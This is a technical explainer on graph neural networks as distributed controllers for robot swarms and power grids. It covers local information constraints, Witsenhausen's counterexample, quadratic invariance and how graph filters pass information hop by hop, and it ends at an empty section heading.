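# Graph neural networks as distributed controllers: locality, permutation equivariance and local information constraints

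## What does it mean to control a network with only local information?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on data attached to the nodes of a graph and passes intermediate results along the graph's edges. GNNs are best known for making predictions on graphs whose nodes may be atoms in a molecule or members of a social network. Control engineers also use them to choose actions for groups of machines. The nodes may then be robots in a swarm or generators in a power grid, and the edges are the radio or data links between them. Each machine runs its own copy of the same small computation on its own measurements and on messages from the machines it is linked to, and the result is its next action. Together, these computations control the group, although no machine ever holds all the data.

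The best performance such a controller can achieve depends on how well a group can pursue a common goal when each member has only part of the information. Control theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, before such controllers used neural networks. It is very hard in general, with one important class of exceptions.

### A flock and a power grid

A *network system* is a set of agents that must together meet a common goal. Agent $i$ has state $x_i(t)$ and takes action $u_i(t)$ at time step $t$. The matrices $X(t)$ and $U(t)$ collect the states and actions of all $N$ agents, with one row per agent. The next states depend on the current states and actions and on chance, and a cost $c(X(t),U(t))$ measures how far the group is from its goal. A good controller keeps the total cost over time low.

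Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019) simulated a flock of 100 robots in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*. Each robot's state is its position $r_i$ and velocity $v_i$, and its action is an acceleration. The cost is the variance of the velocities, summed over the run, so it is zero when all the robots fly the same way at the same speed throughout. Two robots can exchange messages when they are within some radius $R$ of each other. This determines the *communication graph*, whose nodes are agents and whose edges join agents that can exchange messages directly.

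In a power grid, the agents are generating units. A unit's state might be its phase angle and how far its frequency has drifted from 50 or 60 hertz, and its action might be a change in the power it feeds in. The cost might be a sum of squared frequency errors plus a penalty on control effort. The communication graph consists of data links, but the units are also physically connected by transmission lines, so a disturbance at one unit reaches the others even when no messages are sent. The flock has no such physical coupling, since each robot's acceleration moves only that robot.

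A *central controller* computes every action from the current state of the whole network. For the flock, Tolstaya and colleagues used this one:

$$u_i^* = -\sum_{j=1}^{N}(v_i - v_j) - \sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_{r_i} U(r_i, r_j)$$

The first sum pulls robot $i$'s velocity towards those of the other robots. The second prevents collisions through a potential $U$ that is infinite at distance zero, lowest at distance 1 and flat beyond a distance $\rho$. To run this rule, a robot needs the velocity of every other robot. A local version uses the same formula but sums only over the robots within radius $R$. With $R = \rho$, as in these experiments, the two rules differ only in the velocity term, because the potential is flat beyond that distance. Both rules settle into the same configurations, but the local one usually takes longer to align the velocities.

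The central rule is generally the right choice for a small team. But it requires collecting all the measurements in one place and sending back all the actions, and this traffic causes delays as the team grows. The centre is also a single point of failure, and a component that loses its link to it receives no control at all.

### What each agent has, and how old it is

In a *distributed controller* (many authors write "decentralised"), each agent's action depends only on the information allowed by the *local information structure*, which specifies which measurements each agent may use and how old they are. In the standard structure, each agent can pass what it has to its neighbours at every time step, so information travels one edge per step.

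To write this down, let $\mathcal{N}_j$ be the set of agents that share an edge with agent $j$. The *k-hop neighbourhood* of agent $i$ is the set of all agents that can reach $i$ in at most $k$ edges. It grows by taking in neighbours of neighbours:

$$\mathcal{N}_i^0 = \{i\}, \qquad \mathcal{N}_i^{k+1} = \mathcal{N}_i^k \cup \bigcup_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i^k} \mathcal{N}_j$$

In Gama, Li and colleagues (2020), *Synthesizing Decentralized Controllers with Graph Neural Networks and Imitation Learning*, the information available to agent $i$ at time $t$ is then

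$$\mathcal{X}_i(t) = \bigcup_{k \ge 0} \{\, x_j(t-k) : j \in \mathcal{N}_i^k \,\}$$

and a distributed controller is any collection of rules $u_i(t) = \pi_i(\mathcal{X}_i(t))$.

Suppose five agents are in a line, numbered 1 to 5. Agent 1 has its own current state, agent 2's state from one step ago, agent 3's from two steps ago, and so on to agent 5's from four steps ago. It also has older states if it stored them. Agent 3 is in the middle, so its latest information about any other agent is at most two steps old. The most recent state of agent 5 is therefore four steps old for agent 1 and two steps old for agent 3, while agent 5 has its own current state.

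The formula assumes that messages, sensing and control all run on one clock. If the radio is much faster than the control loop, messages can travel several hops in one control step. The formula also doesn't specify what counts as an agent's own state. A robot that measures its neighbours' relative velocities with its own sensors gets that information without a communication delay, and Tolstaya and colleagues include such measurements in $x_i$.

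### Why the central solution does not carry over

The *linear-quadratic regulator*, the textbook case of optimal control, shows the problem clearly. The dynamics are linear, $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)$, and the cost is quadratic, a sum over time of $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$. The optimal controller is also linear, $u(t) = Kx(t)$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix that standard software computes from $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. For a network system, $K$ in general has non-zero entries everywhere. As Gama and Sojoudi (2021) point out in *Distributed Linear-Quadratic Control with Graph Neural Networks*, computing a component's optimal action therefore requires the states of components far beyond those it is directly connected to.

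This happens even when the problem looks thoroughly local. Put three agents in a line, give each a single number $x_i$, and let each shift its own number by $u_i$, once. The cost is the effort $u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2$ plus the squared differences between neighbours after the shift, $(x_1'-x_2')^2+(x_2'-x_3')^2$. No agent can move another's number, and the cost never compares agents 1 and 3. Setting the derivatives to zero gives agent 1's best action:

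$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{8}\left(-3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3\right)$$

Agent 3's number is in there because agent 2 is going to move, and where it moves depends on agent 3.

Over many steps, agent 1 would eventually receive $x_3$ through agent 2, but by then the value would be two steps old. To work out the current value, agent 1 would have to reconstruct what agent 3 has done since, which depends on information agent 1 does not yet have. This is why a distributed controller has to store and process a history, while a central controller can use the current state alone. It is also why agents that share an objective can still take conflicting actions.

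In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed that the best distributed controller is not always a linear function of the available history, even with just two controllers and two time steps. Finding the best controller therefore can't always be reduced to finding the coefficients of a linear function.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

*A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) disproves the common conjecture that nonlinear controllers cannot outperform linear ones when the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian. The conjecture is true when a single station with perfect memory takes all the actions, and Witsenhausen's problem removes only the perfect-memory assumption.

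A number $x_0$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Controller 1 first observes $x_0$ exactly and adds a correction $u_1$, which gives $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$ and incurs a penalty of $k^2u_1^2$. Controller 2 then observes only $y = x_1 + v$, where $v$ is Gaussian noise of variance 1, and subtracts a number $u_2$. This action has no penalty, but the remainder, $x_2 = x_1 - u_2$, incurs a penalty of $x_2^2$. The goal is to minimise the expected total penalty, $k^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[x_2^2]$.

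Controller 1 observes the state exactly but is penalized for acting, while controller 2 acts without penalty but has only a noisy observation. If controller 2 also knew $x_0$, controller 1 could do nothing, controller 2 could subtract $x_0$, and the cost would be zero. Without $x_0$, the first action both moves the state and affects what controller 2 can infer from its noisy observation.

The classic test case has $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. Witsenhausen's formula for the cost of the best affine pair of controllers (linear plus a constant) is $1 - k^2$ when $k\sigma = 1$ and $k$ is below one half, so the cost here is 0.96. Suppose instead that controller 1 uses a crude nonlinear rule that moves every positive $x_0$ to $+5$ and every negative one to $-5$. Controller 2 then has to distinguish two values ten units apart through noise of size one. It almost never errs, and its part of the cost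 is below 0.0001. The total cost is about 0.404, nearly all of it from controller 1's move. Witsenhausen added that this design is far from optimal, and that the optimum, which he proved to exist, "is not known".

Wu and Verdú (2011) explain in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* what goes wrong with linear rules. A linear first move keeps the state Gaussian. Among all distributions of a given variance, the Gaussian takes controller 1 the least control effort to produce but is the hardest for controller 2 to estimate through noise. The estimation error is a concave function of the distribution, which makes the minimisation non-convex, so a search that only goes downhill can stop at a poor solution. Along the line $k\sigma = 1$, the ratio of the best affine cost to the optimal cost goes to infinity as $\sigma$ grows.

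More than half a century later, the optimum still has no closed form in the region where it is nonlinear, but the boundary of that region is now known exactly. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proved that linear controllers are optimal for every $k$ when $\sigma \le \frac{1}{2}$, and that for larger $\sigma$ they are optimal exactly when $k$ is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, so the classic test case at $k = 0.2$ is far below it. Below the threshold, the ratio of the optimal first controller's output $x_1$ to its input $x_0$ does not converge as the input grows but keeps moving between two different limits, which earlier numerical solutions had not suggested. No formula built from finitely many arithmetic operations, exponentials and comparisons behaves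 this way, so no neural network of finite size with the usual tanh or ReLU units can be the exact optimum.

Lu and Li's theorem is less of an obstacle to learned controllers than it sounds, because it concerns exact representation and does not limit how close an approximation can come to the optimal cost. Wu and Verdú showed that even step functions can come arbitrarily close to it. Grover, Park and Sahai proved in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) that strategies based on rounding the state to a grid of values stay within a constant factor of the optimal cost across all parameter values.

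Other variants are much harder to solve. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that computing the best strategy is NP-complete in a discrete version where all quantities are integers and the distributions of the initial state and the noise are part of the input. Olshevsky (2019), in *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, proved that approximating the best strategy is also hard. With $n$ possible initial states and up to $n^2$ noise values, finding a strategy whose cost is within a factor of $n^{2-\epsilon}$ of the best one is NP-hard for any $\epsilon > 0$. Olshevsky notes that such results do not apply to the original Gaussian problem. They rule out a general algorithm that takes any distributions and efficiently returns a near-optimal pair of rules.

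In longer chains, as in any network with relaying, an intermediate controller has to decode a signal and re-encode it for the next controller through the same action that regulates the state. Zhu and Başar (2026) study this problem in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, where each controller sees only a noisy version of the state its predecessor left behind. Even after restricting all the signalling controllers to linear rules, they found three separate local minima in a three-stage problem.

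### When the constrained problem becomes convex

The exception is a condition called *quadratic invariance*, due to Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall. It applies to linear systems with linear controllers. Let $G$ be the matrix that describes how each action affects each measurement over time, let $K$ be the controller, which maps measurements back to actions, and let $S$ be the set of controllers that respect the information constraint. Rotkowitz and Martins (2011), in *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint*, state the condition like this: $S$ is quadratically invariant under $G$ if

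$$KGK \in S \quad \text{for every } K \in S.$$

Read from right to left, $KGK$ describes a path through the physical system. One agent acts on a measurement, the action affects what a second agent measures, and the second agent acts on that. Whenever this can happen, the condition requires that the constraint already allow the second agent to use the first agent's measurement directly.

Quadratic invariance helps because it makes the problem convex after a change of variables. The performance of the closed loop depends on $K$ through $Q = K(I-GK)^{-1}$, which is nonlinear in $K$ and makes the cost non-convex. For a stable system, the cost is the norm of an affine function of $Q$, so it is convex in $Q$. The constraint applies to $K$, but $Q$ expands into $K + KGK + KGKGK + \dots$, and under quadratic invariance every term lies in $S$. The constraint on $K$ therefore becomes the same constraint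 on $Q$, and the problem becomes convex. Lessard and Lall (2013), in *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis*, later proved the converse, that quadratically invariant problems are the only ones for which this change of variables yields a convex set.

When the constraint consists of delays, Rotkowitz and Martins give a test for quadratic invariance that needs no algebra. It applies when each unit has its own controller and relaying a message through a third unit is never faster than sending it directly. Quadratic invariance then holds if messages travel between every pair of units at least as fast as physical effects do.

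A power grid can pass this test if each unit's next state depends on its own present state and those of its neighbors, and messages travel along the same lines at one hop per step. A unit's action then takes $d+1$ steps to affect the state of a unit $d$ hops away, while a message reporting the first unit's state takes $d$ steps. Units therefore can't communicate anything through the physics that they couldn't have sent sooner by message, which removes the incentive to signal that made Witsenhausen's problem hard.

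If the data links are cut, each unit acts on its own measurements alone. With two units, the controller is then a diagonal matrix with entries $K_1$ and $K_2$. The top right entry of $KGK$ is $K_1G_{12}K_2$, which is non-zero whenever unit 2's action affects unit 1's measurement. The constraint requires this entry to be zero, so quadratic invariance fails if either unit affects the other's measurement. Rotkowitz and Martins also give an algorithm that restores quadratic invariance by adding as few links as possible. When every unit affects every other, directly or through others, the algorithm adds every link, which gives a central controller.

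A third case, between these two, is important for GNNs. The data links remain, but units stop relaying messages after, say, three hops. The physical effect of a unit four hops away still arrives after five steps, but its message never does. Capping a controller's *reach*, the largest number of hops from which information can affect an agent's action, therefore destroys the property in any grid with units farther apart than the cap.

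Even where quadratic invariance holds, Gama and Sojoudi observe that many of the convex formulations lead to complex controllers that do not scale with the size of the network. The theory does not cover the flock, because it assumes a fixed information constraint, whereas the robots' accelerations determine which of them will be in radio range of each other.

### Searching only among controllers that cannot cheat

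The remaining option is to give up on finding the optimum over all distributed controllers. We can instead choose a family of functions with adjustable parameters, all of which use only the information in $\mathcal{X}_i(t)$, and search for the best parameters. Every setting of the parameters satisfies the information constraint, so the optimisation doesn't need to enforce it. The search is then over a list of numbers rather than all possible functions, and ordinary machine-learning software can handle it.

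The family could consist of linear rules, which researchers have studied in detail, but Witsenhausen's result gives a reason to want nonlinear ones. Each agent could have its own neural network, but the number of parameters would then grow with the number of agents. Gama and colleagues instead use GNNs, which consist of *graph filters* with a simple nonlinear function between them. A graph filter collects information hop by hop through exchanges between neighbours, using the same coefficients at every agent.

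A distributed controller learned within a chosen family is likely to be suboptimal, and it is hard to measure by how much. Ideally, we would compare its cost with that of the best distributed controller, but for most network systems nobody can compute that. The cost of the best central controller is available far more often, and no distributed controller can do better because it works under an extra constraint. But when a learned controller falls short of the central one, we cannot tell from the gap alone how much is unavoidable with local information and how much comes from the chosen family or the training.

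## How does a graph filter carry information from one neighbour to the next?

All communication in the GNN controllers of Gama and colleagues happens inside the graph filters, because the nonlinear functions between them work at each agent separately. In a filter, neighbours exchange running sums for a fixed number of rounds, and each agent then takes a weighted combination of what it has gathered.

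### One multiplication is one round of messages

A *graph signal* assigns a number to each node, such as a temperature at each sensor or a speed at each robot. With $N$ nodes, the signal is a column $x$ of $N$ numbers. If each node has $F$ numbers, the signal is a matrix $X$ with $F$ columns, like the state matrix $X(t)$ of a network system.

The *support matrix* $S$ records which agents can exchange messages, information that $X$ does not contain. It is an $N \times N$ matrix whose entry $s_{ij}$ can be non-zero only if $i = j$ or agents $i$ and $j$ share an edge. Signal-processing papers often call it the graph shift operator. The simplest choice is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every edge and a 0 everywhere else.

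Row $i$ of the product $SX$ is

$$[SX]_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{ij}\,x_j = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i \cup \{i\}} s_{ij}\,x_j$$

The first sum runs over the whole network and the second only over agent $i$ and its neighbours. They are equal because every omitted term has a zero coefficient. So if all agents send their rows of $X$ to their neighbours, agent $i$ can compute its row of $SX$ from the messages it receives. As Gama and Sojoudi point out, it needs only the weights on its own links, so no agent has to store $S$ or a map of the network.

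To compute $S^2X$, the agents repeat the step on the result. Agent $i$ now holds row $i$ of $SX$, sends it to its neighbours, and sums the rows it receives using the same weights. In general $S^kX = S(S^{k-1}X)$, so computing $S^kX$ takes $k$ rounds, each using only existing links. Multiplying by $S^k$ directly would require long-range links, because $S^k$ usually has non-zero entries between agents that are $k$ hops apart.

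A *graph filter* adds up the results of all the rounds:

$$Y = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k$$

The matrices $H_k$ are the *filter taps*, and training sets their entries. Each has $F$ rows and $G$ columns, where $G$ is how many numbers each agent ends up with. Multiplying $X$ on the left by $S^k$ combines numbers from different agents, so it has to follow the links. $H_k$ can be any $F \times G$ matrix, because multiplying on the right by it only combines numbers that one agent already holds. Since all agents share the taps, a filter with six numbers per state, two per action and $K = 3$ has 48 coefficients, whether there are 50 robots or 5,000.

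The order $K$ is also the filter's reach, because nothing from more than $K$ hops away can enter the sum.

### Five robots in a line

Number five robots 1 to 5 along a line, with a link between each robot and the next. Robot 1 starts with the value 5 and the others with 0, so $x = (5,0,0,0,0)$. Use the adjacency matrix for $S$ and the taps 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which are plain numbers here because each robot has one number in and one out. The matrices are

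$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&1&0&0\\ 0&2&0&1&0\\ 1&0&2&0&1\\ 0&1&0&2&0\\ 0&0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the filter's output is $y = x + 0.5\,Sx + 0.25\,S^2x$:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Robot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $Sx$ | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $S^2x$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
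| $y$ | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |

The robots can do the same calculation by passing messages. In round one, every robot sends its starting value to its neighbours. Robot 2 receives 5 from robot 1 and 0 from robot 3, and stores the sum, 5. Every other robot receives only zeros. In round two, every robot sends the sum it stored in round one. Robot 2 sends 5 to robots 1 and 3, which each store 5. Each robot then multiplies its starting value by 1, its first sum by 0.5 and its second sum by 0.25, and adds the three. Robot 3 gets $0.25 \times 5 = 1.25$.

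Robots 4 and 5 receive only zeros, whatever the values of the three taps, because they are three and four hops from robot 1 and the filter stops after two rounds.

The 5 that robot 1 stores in round two is its own value, sent back by robot 2. The entry of $S^k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ counts the walks of length $k$ between the two agents, including walks that double back. After two rounds, an agent's own value has returned once from each neighbour, so the diagonal entries of $S^2$ are the agents' numbers of neighbours, here 1 or 2. A third round would give $S^3x = (0,10,0,5,0)$. Robot 2 would store 10 because two walks of length three lead from robot 1 to robot 2, namely 1→2→1→2 and 1→2→3→2.

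The taps can cancel this echo only if all agents have the same number of neighbours. If the five robots stood in a ring, the taps $-2, 0, 1$ would give each robot the sum of the values exactly two hops away. On the line, the same taps give each end robot the value two hops away minus its own, because it has one neighbour instead of two.

### What travels over a link

In each round, each robot in the example sends one number over each link, a sum rather than a list of the values it has received. Tolstaya and colleagues stress that the robots in their flock likewise pass on an aggregate of their neighbours' states.

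If robots forwarded lists of individual states, the lists would grow with every round. Suppose robots stand on a large square grid, each with four neighbours, and each broadcasts to all its neighbours at once. For every robot to learn the individual states of all robots within three hops, a robot in the interior has to broadcast 13 states, its own and those of the 12 robots within two hops. A graph filter of order 3 takes three broadcasts, each the length of one state. For ten hops, forwarding lists takes 181 states and the filter takes 10. On a line, where neighbourhoods grow slowly, the gap is much smaller, at 19 against 10. *Complex-Valued GNNs for Distributed Basis-Invariant Control of Planar Systems* (2026) describes forwarding individual states as "expensive flood routing", and Tolstaya and colleagues note that explicit message passing between all team members makes traffic grow faster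 than the team.

*Distributed Signal Processing via Chebyshev Polynomial Approximation* (Shuman, Vandergheynst and colleagues, 2011) counts $2K|E|$ messages of one number each for a network with $|E|$ links, one in each direction over every link in each of $K$ rounds. That makes 16 messages in the five-robot example, or ten transmissions if each radio transmission reaches all neighbours at once. If each state has $F$ numbers, each message is $F$ times as long. Each agent applies the taps after the sums arrive, so they add no traffic.

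*Autoregressive Moving Average Graph Filtering* (2016) reports that each agent communicates $K$ values per neighbour, so if the number of neighbours stays bounded, an agent's communication load does not depend on the size of the network. *Polynomial graph filter of multiple shifts and distributed implementation of inverse filtering* (2020) shows the same for communication, computation and memory in a more general filter that combines several support matrices.

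Total traffic still grows with the number of links. In *One Future, Every Robot* (2026), each robot sends 256 bytes over each link at each step to help its neighbours predict the state of the swarm, although these messages come from a recurrent network and not from a plain graph filter. A robot with four neighbours receives 1,024 bytes per step in a swarm of any size, but doubling the number of links doubles the total traffic.

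Because a robot adds the values it receives, it can't tell where each one came from. If the line starts with $(0,0,0,0,5)$ instead of $(5,0,0,0,0)$, the 5 reaches robot 3 from robot 4 instead of robot 2, but after adding its messages robot 3 stores 0, 0 and 5 and outputs 1.25 in both cases. Starting from $(2,0,0,0,3)$ also gives it the same stored values and output.

Whether the sum or maximum of neighbours' messages keeps enough information depends on the task. Zhou, Shetye and colleagues (2026) built *NeuroMesh*, a software framework for running neural networks across teams of ground and aerial robots. They consider sums and maxima sufficient for control tasks that resemble reaching consensus, but not for estimating depth from several robots' cameras, because the network has to compare each pair of views. Their framework therefore also offers a mode in which a robot processes each neighbour's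 message separately, together with its own data, and keeps one result per neighbour, so the output grows with the number of neighbours.

### Choosing the support matrix

Any matrix can serve as $S$ if its entries are zero for every pair of distinct agents that aren't neighbours, and the choice determines what an agent computes in each round. The table shows four common options and what each does to the starting values $(5,0,0,0,0)$ on the line. Here $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of agent $i$.

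| Support matrix | What agent $i$ computes | $Sx$ on the line | Range of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency $A$ | sum of the neighbours' values | $(0, 5, 0, 0, 0)$ | within $\pm$ the largest $d_i$ |
| Neighbour average $D^{-1}A$ | mean of the neighbours' values | $(0, 2.5, 0, 0, 0)$ | $-1$ to $1$ |
| Normalised adjacency $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ | sum with weights $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$ | $(0, 3.54, 0, 0, 0)$ | $-1$ to $1$ |
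| Laplacian $L = D - A$ | sum of the differences $x_i - x_j$ | $(5, -5, 0, 0, 0)$ | $0$ to the largest $d_i + d_j$ over a link |

$D$ is the diagonal matrix of the numbers $d_i$. An agent can count its own neighbours, so of the four matrices, only the normalised adjacency also requires it to know how many neighbours each of its neighbours has.

The Laplacian suits tasks in which agents should agree, because its output is zero at any agent that already matches its neighbours. For example, the velocity term in the local flocking rule of Tolstaya and colleagues, $-\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}(v_i - v_j)$, is row $i$ of $-LV$, where $V$ holds the robots' velocities. This term is a graph filter of order 1 with $S = L$, $H_0 = 0$ and $H_1 = -I$.

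When a graph filter uses the adjacency matrix, its output can grow sharply as robots gain neighbours. Suppose every robot holds the value 1 and the filter taps are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A robot well inside a long line gets $1 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 4 = 3$. In a group of 100 robots that are all within range of each other, every robot gets $1 + 0.5 \times 99 + 0.25 \times 99^2$, or about 2,501. If the output is an acceleration, robots that bunch together like this will accelerate about 800 times as hard as the robot in the line. With the normalised adjacency matrix, each robot in the fully linked group gets 1.75.

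Normalising also discards the number of neighbours, so an agent can't tell from the average whether it has two or ninety-nine. Gama and colleagues use the plain adjacency matrix for flocking, while Ribeiro, Gao and Parada Mayorga (2020), in *Distributed Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, use the normalised one for a team that has to agree on a velocity. Gama and colleagues add that no single choice has done better than the others across a wide range of problems.

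### The frequency response

A filter multiplies each eigenvector of the adjacency matrix by a single number, which gives a compact description of its effect on the whole network. If the robots on the line hold the values $(1, 1, 0, -1, -1)$ and each adds up its neighbours' values, the result is the same signal. This signal is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and the filter multiplies it by $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$. Each round flips all the signs of the signal $(1, -1, 0, 1, -1)$, so its eigenvalue is $-1$ and the filter multiplies it by $1 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$.

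In general, if $Sv = \lambda v$ then $S^kv = \lambda^k v$, and the filter multiplies $v$ by

$$h(\lambda) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} h_k \lambda^k$$

This polynomial is the filter's *frequency response*. With matrix taps there is one such polynomial for each pair of an input number and an output number, so $F \times G$ of them. On the five-robot line the adjacency matrix has five eigenvalues, and for the example $h(\lambda) = 1 + 0.5\lambda + 0.25\lambda^2$:

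| Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | $-1.73$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1.73$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h(\lambda)$ | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.62 |

When $S$ is symmetric, any signal is a sum of orthogonal eigenvectors of $S$. The filter scales each eigenvector by its own factor and adds the results. The eigenvector for eigenvalue 1.73 has the same sign at all five robots, and the one for $-1.73$ alternates in sign from robot to robot. This filter therefore amplifies what neighbours have in common and slightly shrinks what alternates between them.

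The word "frequency" comes from this contrast between smooth and jagged signals. The contrast is clearest for the Laplacian, where the eigenvalue of a unit-length eigenvector equals the sum of its squared differences across all links. Low eigenvalues therefore belong to signals that change little between neighbours, and a constant signal has eigenvalue 0. The adjacency matrix reverses this order, so its largest eigenvalue belongs to the smoothest signal.

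Shuman and colleagues used this to remove noise from sensor readings. They simulated 500 sensors at random places in a square, gave each a value that varied smoothly with position, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Neighbours had similar true values but different noise, so the filter used the response $1/(1+2\lambda)$ on the Laplacian, which keeps a constant signal as it is and cuts a component with $\lambda = 4$ to a ninth of its size. A polynomial of order 20 closely approximates this function, so 20 rounds of messages between neighbours were enough. Over 1,000 random networks, the mean squared error fell from 0.250 to 0.013. The sensors did not have to compute any eigenvalues. Each needed only the polynomial's coefficients, its own links and an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, which can be found from the number and weights of the sensors' links.

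The polynomial $h$ depends only on the taps. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, draw it as one fixed curve, and a graph's eigenvalues determine the points at which the filter evaluates it. A longer line has more eigenvalues, but those of its adjacency matrix all lie between $-2$ and 2, where the example's curve runs between 0.75 and 3. This filter can therefore at most triple the size of a signal on a line, however many robots join.

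The height and steepness of the curve both affect what happens when a controller runs, and results on stability use both. Gama and Sojoudi use height to define the size of a filter with one input and one output, as the largest value of $|h(\lambda)|$ over an interval that contains the eigenvalues of every graph the filter has to work on. Steepness matters because the eigenvalues shift when links appear or vanish, and a filter whose curve is steep near those eigenvalues will respond very differently to the new graph.

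The curve also gives the conditions for computing a team-wide average exactly. In a connected network, the Laplacian has the eigenvalue 0 only for constant signals. *Graph Filters for Signal Processing and Machine Learning on Graphs* (Isufi, Gama and colleagues, 2022) explains that a filter with $h(0) = 1$ and $h(\lambda) = 0$ at every other eigenvalue therefore keeps the average and removes everything else. For the five robots in a line, the taps are 1, $-4$, 4.2, $-1.6$ and 0.2. If the signal starts as $(5,0,0,0,0)$, every robot holds exactly 1 after four rounds. Robot 5's only non-zero sum is the 5 it stores in the last round, which is multiplied by 0.2 to give 1.

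Such a filter could reproduce the velocity part of the central flocking rule, which depends only on a robot's own velocity and the team's average, as long as the velocities don't change while the messages travel. The filter never needs more than $N-1$ rounds because, as *Fast Graph Filters for Decentralized Subspace Projection* (2020) notes, any longer filter on the same graph equals one of order $N-1$ with different taps.

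But these taps work on only one graph. If a sixth robot joins the end of the line, and robot 1 starts with 6 and the others with 0, the same taps give the first five robots 1.2 each and the sixth 0, although the average is 1. Larger networks have closely spaced eigenvalues, and Isufi and colleagues report that this causes numerical problems when calculating exact taps. A controller for a swarm whose links keep changing needs a curve that is useful over a range of eigenvalues, even if it is exact at none of them.

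## Why does a graph neural network respect the communication graph by construction?

Stacking graph filters has no advantage over using a single filter of higher order. For example, a filter of order 2 followed by one of order 3 is a filter of order 5, and its output is still a linear function of the agents' states. A GNN therefore applies a nonlinear function after each filter, and each agent must be able to compute this function using only its own information and what it received over its links.

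One *layer* of a GNN is a graph filter followed by a *pointwise nonlinearity*, a function such as tanh that acts separately on each number at each node:

$$X_\ell = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K_\ell} S^k X_{\ell-1} H_{\ell k}\right), \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, and layer $\ell$ has order $K_\ell$ and taps $H_{\ell k}$. The input to the first layer is the states, $X_0 = X(t)$, and the output of the last layer is the actions, $U(t) = X_L$. The designer chooses the number of layers, their orders, and how many numbers each agent holds between layers, and training sets the taps.

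The flocking controllers of Gama and colleagues have two layers. The first layer takes six numbers per robot, uses two to four rounds of messages, and gives each robot 16, 32 or 64 new numbers. The second layer has order 0, so each robot computes its acceleration from its own numbers without sending any more messages.

A second layer that communicates makes each robot send more numbers, because the robots then send their intermediate numbers instead of their states. With six-number states and 32 intermediate numbers, two layers of order 2 require two rounds of six numbers and two rounds of 32, or 76 numbers per robot. A single layer of order 4 reaches just as far and requires 24.

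### The argument in five steps

A computation is *local with reach $r$* if the row it produces for agent $i$ depends only on the rows held by agents in the $r$-hop neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_i^r$. The reach of a GNN follows from the reaches of its parts.

1. Multiplying by $S$ has reach 1, because $s_{ij}$ is zero unless $i = j$ or the two agents share an edge. Multiplying $k$ times has reach $k$.
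2. Multiplying on the right by $H_{\ell k}$ has reach 0. Row $i$ of the product is row $i$ of the input times $H_{\ell k}$, so this step only mixes numbers that agent $i$ already holds.
3. Adding up the terms of the filter gives the reach of the longest one, $K_\ell$.
4. The nonlinearity has reach 0, because it turns each number into another number at the same agent.
5. When one computation follows another, their reaches add. Suppose the later one has reach $r$ and the earlier one reach $q$. Agent $i$'s output depends on intermediate rows at most $r$ hops away, and each of those depends on input rows at most $q$ hops further on. Nothing more than $r + q$ hops from agent $i$ can enter.

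A GNN therefore has a reach of at most $K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_L$.

On the line of five robots, suppose a network has two layers of order 1, each with taps 1 and 0.5 followed by a tanh. Robot 1 starts with 5 and the others with 0. The first filter gives $(5, 2.5, 0, 0, 0)$, which the tanh maps to about $(1.00, 0.99, 0, 0, 0)$. The second filter gives about $(1.49, 1.49, 0.49, 0, 0)$, and the second tanh gives about $(0.90, 0.90, 0.46, 0, 0)$. Robots 4 and 5 would still output 0 if robot 1 had started with 500.

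None of the five steps depends on the values of the taps, so every setting of the weights gives a distributed controller, including the random weights before training and all the weights reached during training. Training therefore needs no penalty for using information from too far away, and no projection step to bring the weights back inside the constraint after each update. However, random weights give a very bad controller, and locality alone does not keep the system stable.

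The argument shows whose data can affect an action, but not how old those data are. The layer's formula uses only current states, so it fits the local information structure only if the agents can finish all rounds of messages within one control step. This assumption is reasonable in the path-planning experiments of Gama and colleagues, where robots move one grid cell at a time and can wait for messages before each move. A flock needs a version of the filter that works with older values, and the five steps also hold for that version.

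A graph neural network with memory also respects the communication graph. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Controllers* (Gama, Tolstaya and Ribeiro, 2020) uses recurrent networks, in which each agent keeps a hidden state and updates it with graph filters. The hidden state contains only information the agent has already received. There is no fixed limit on how many hops that information can travel, because each time step carries it a few hops further.

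### Message passing and attention

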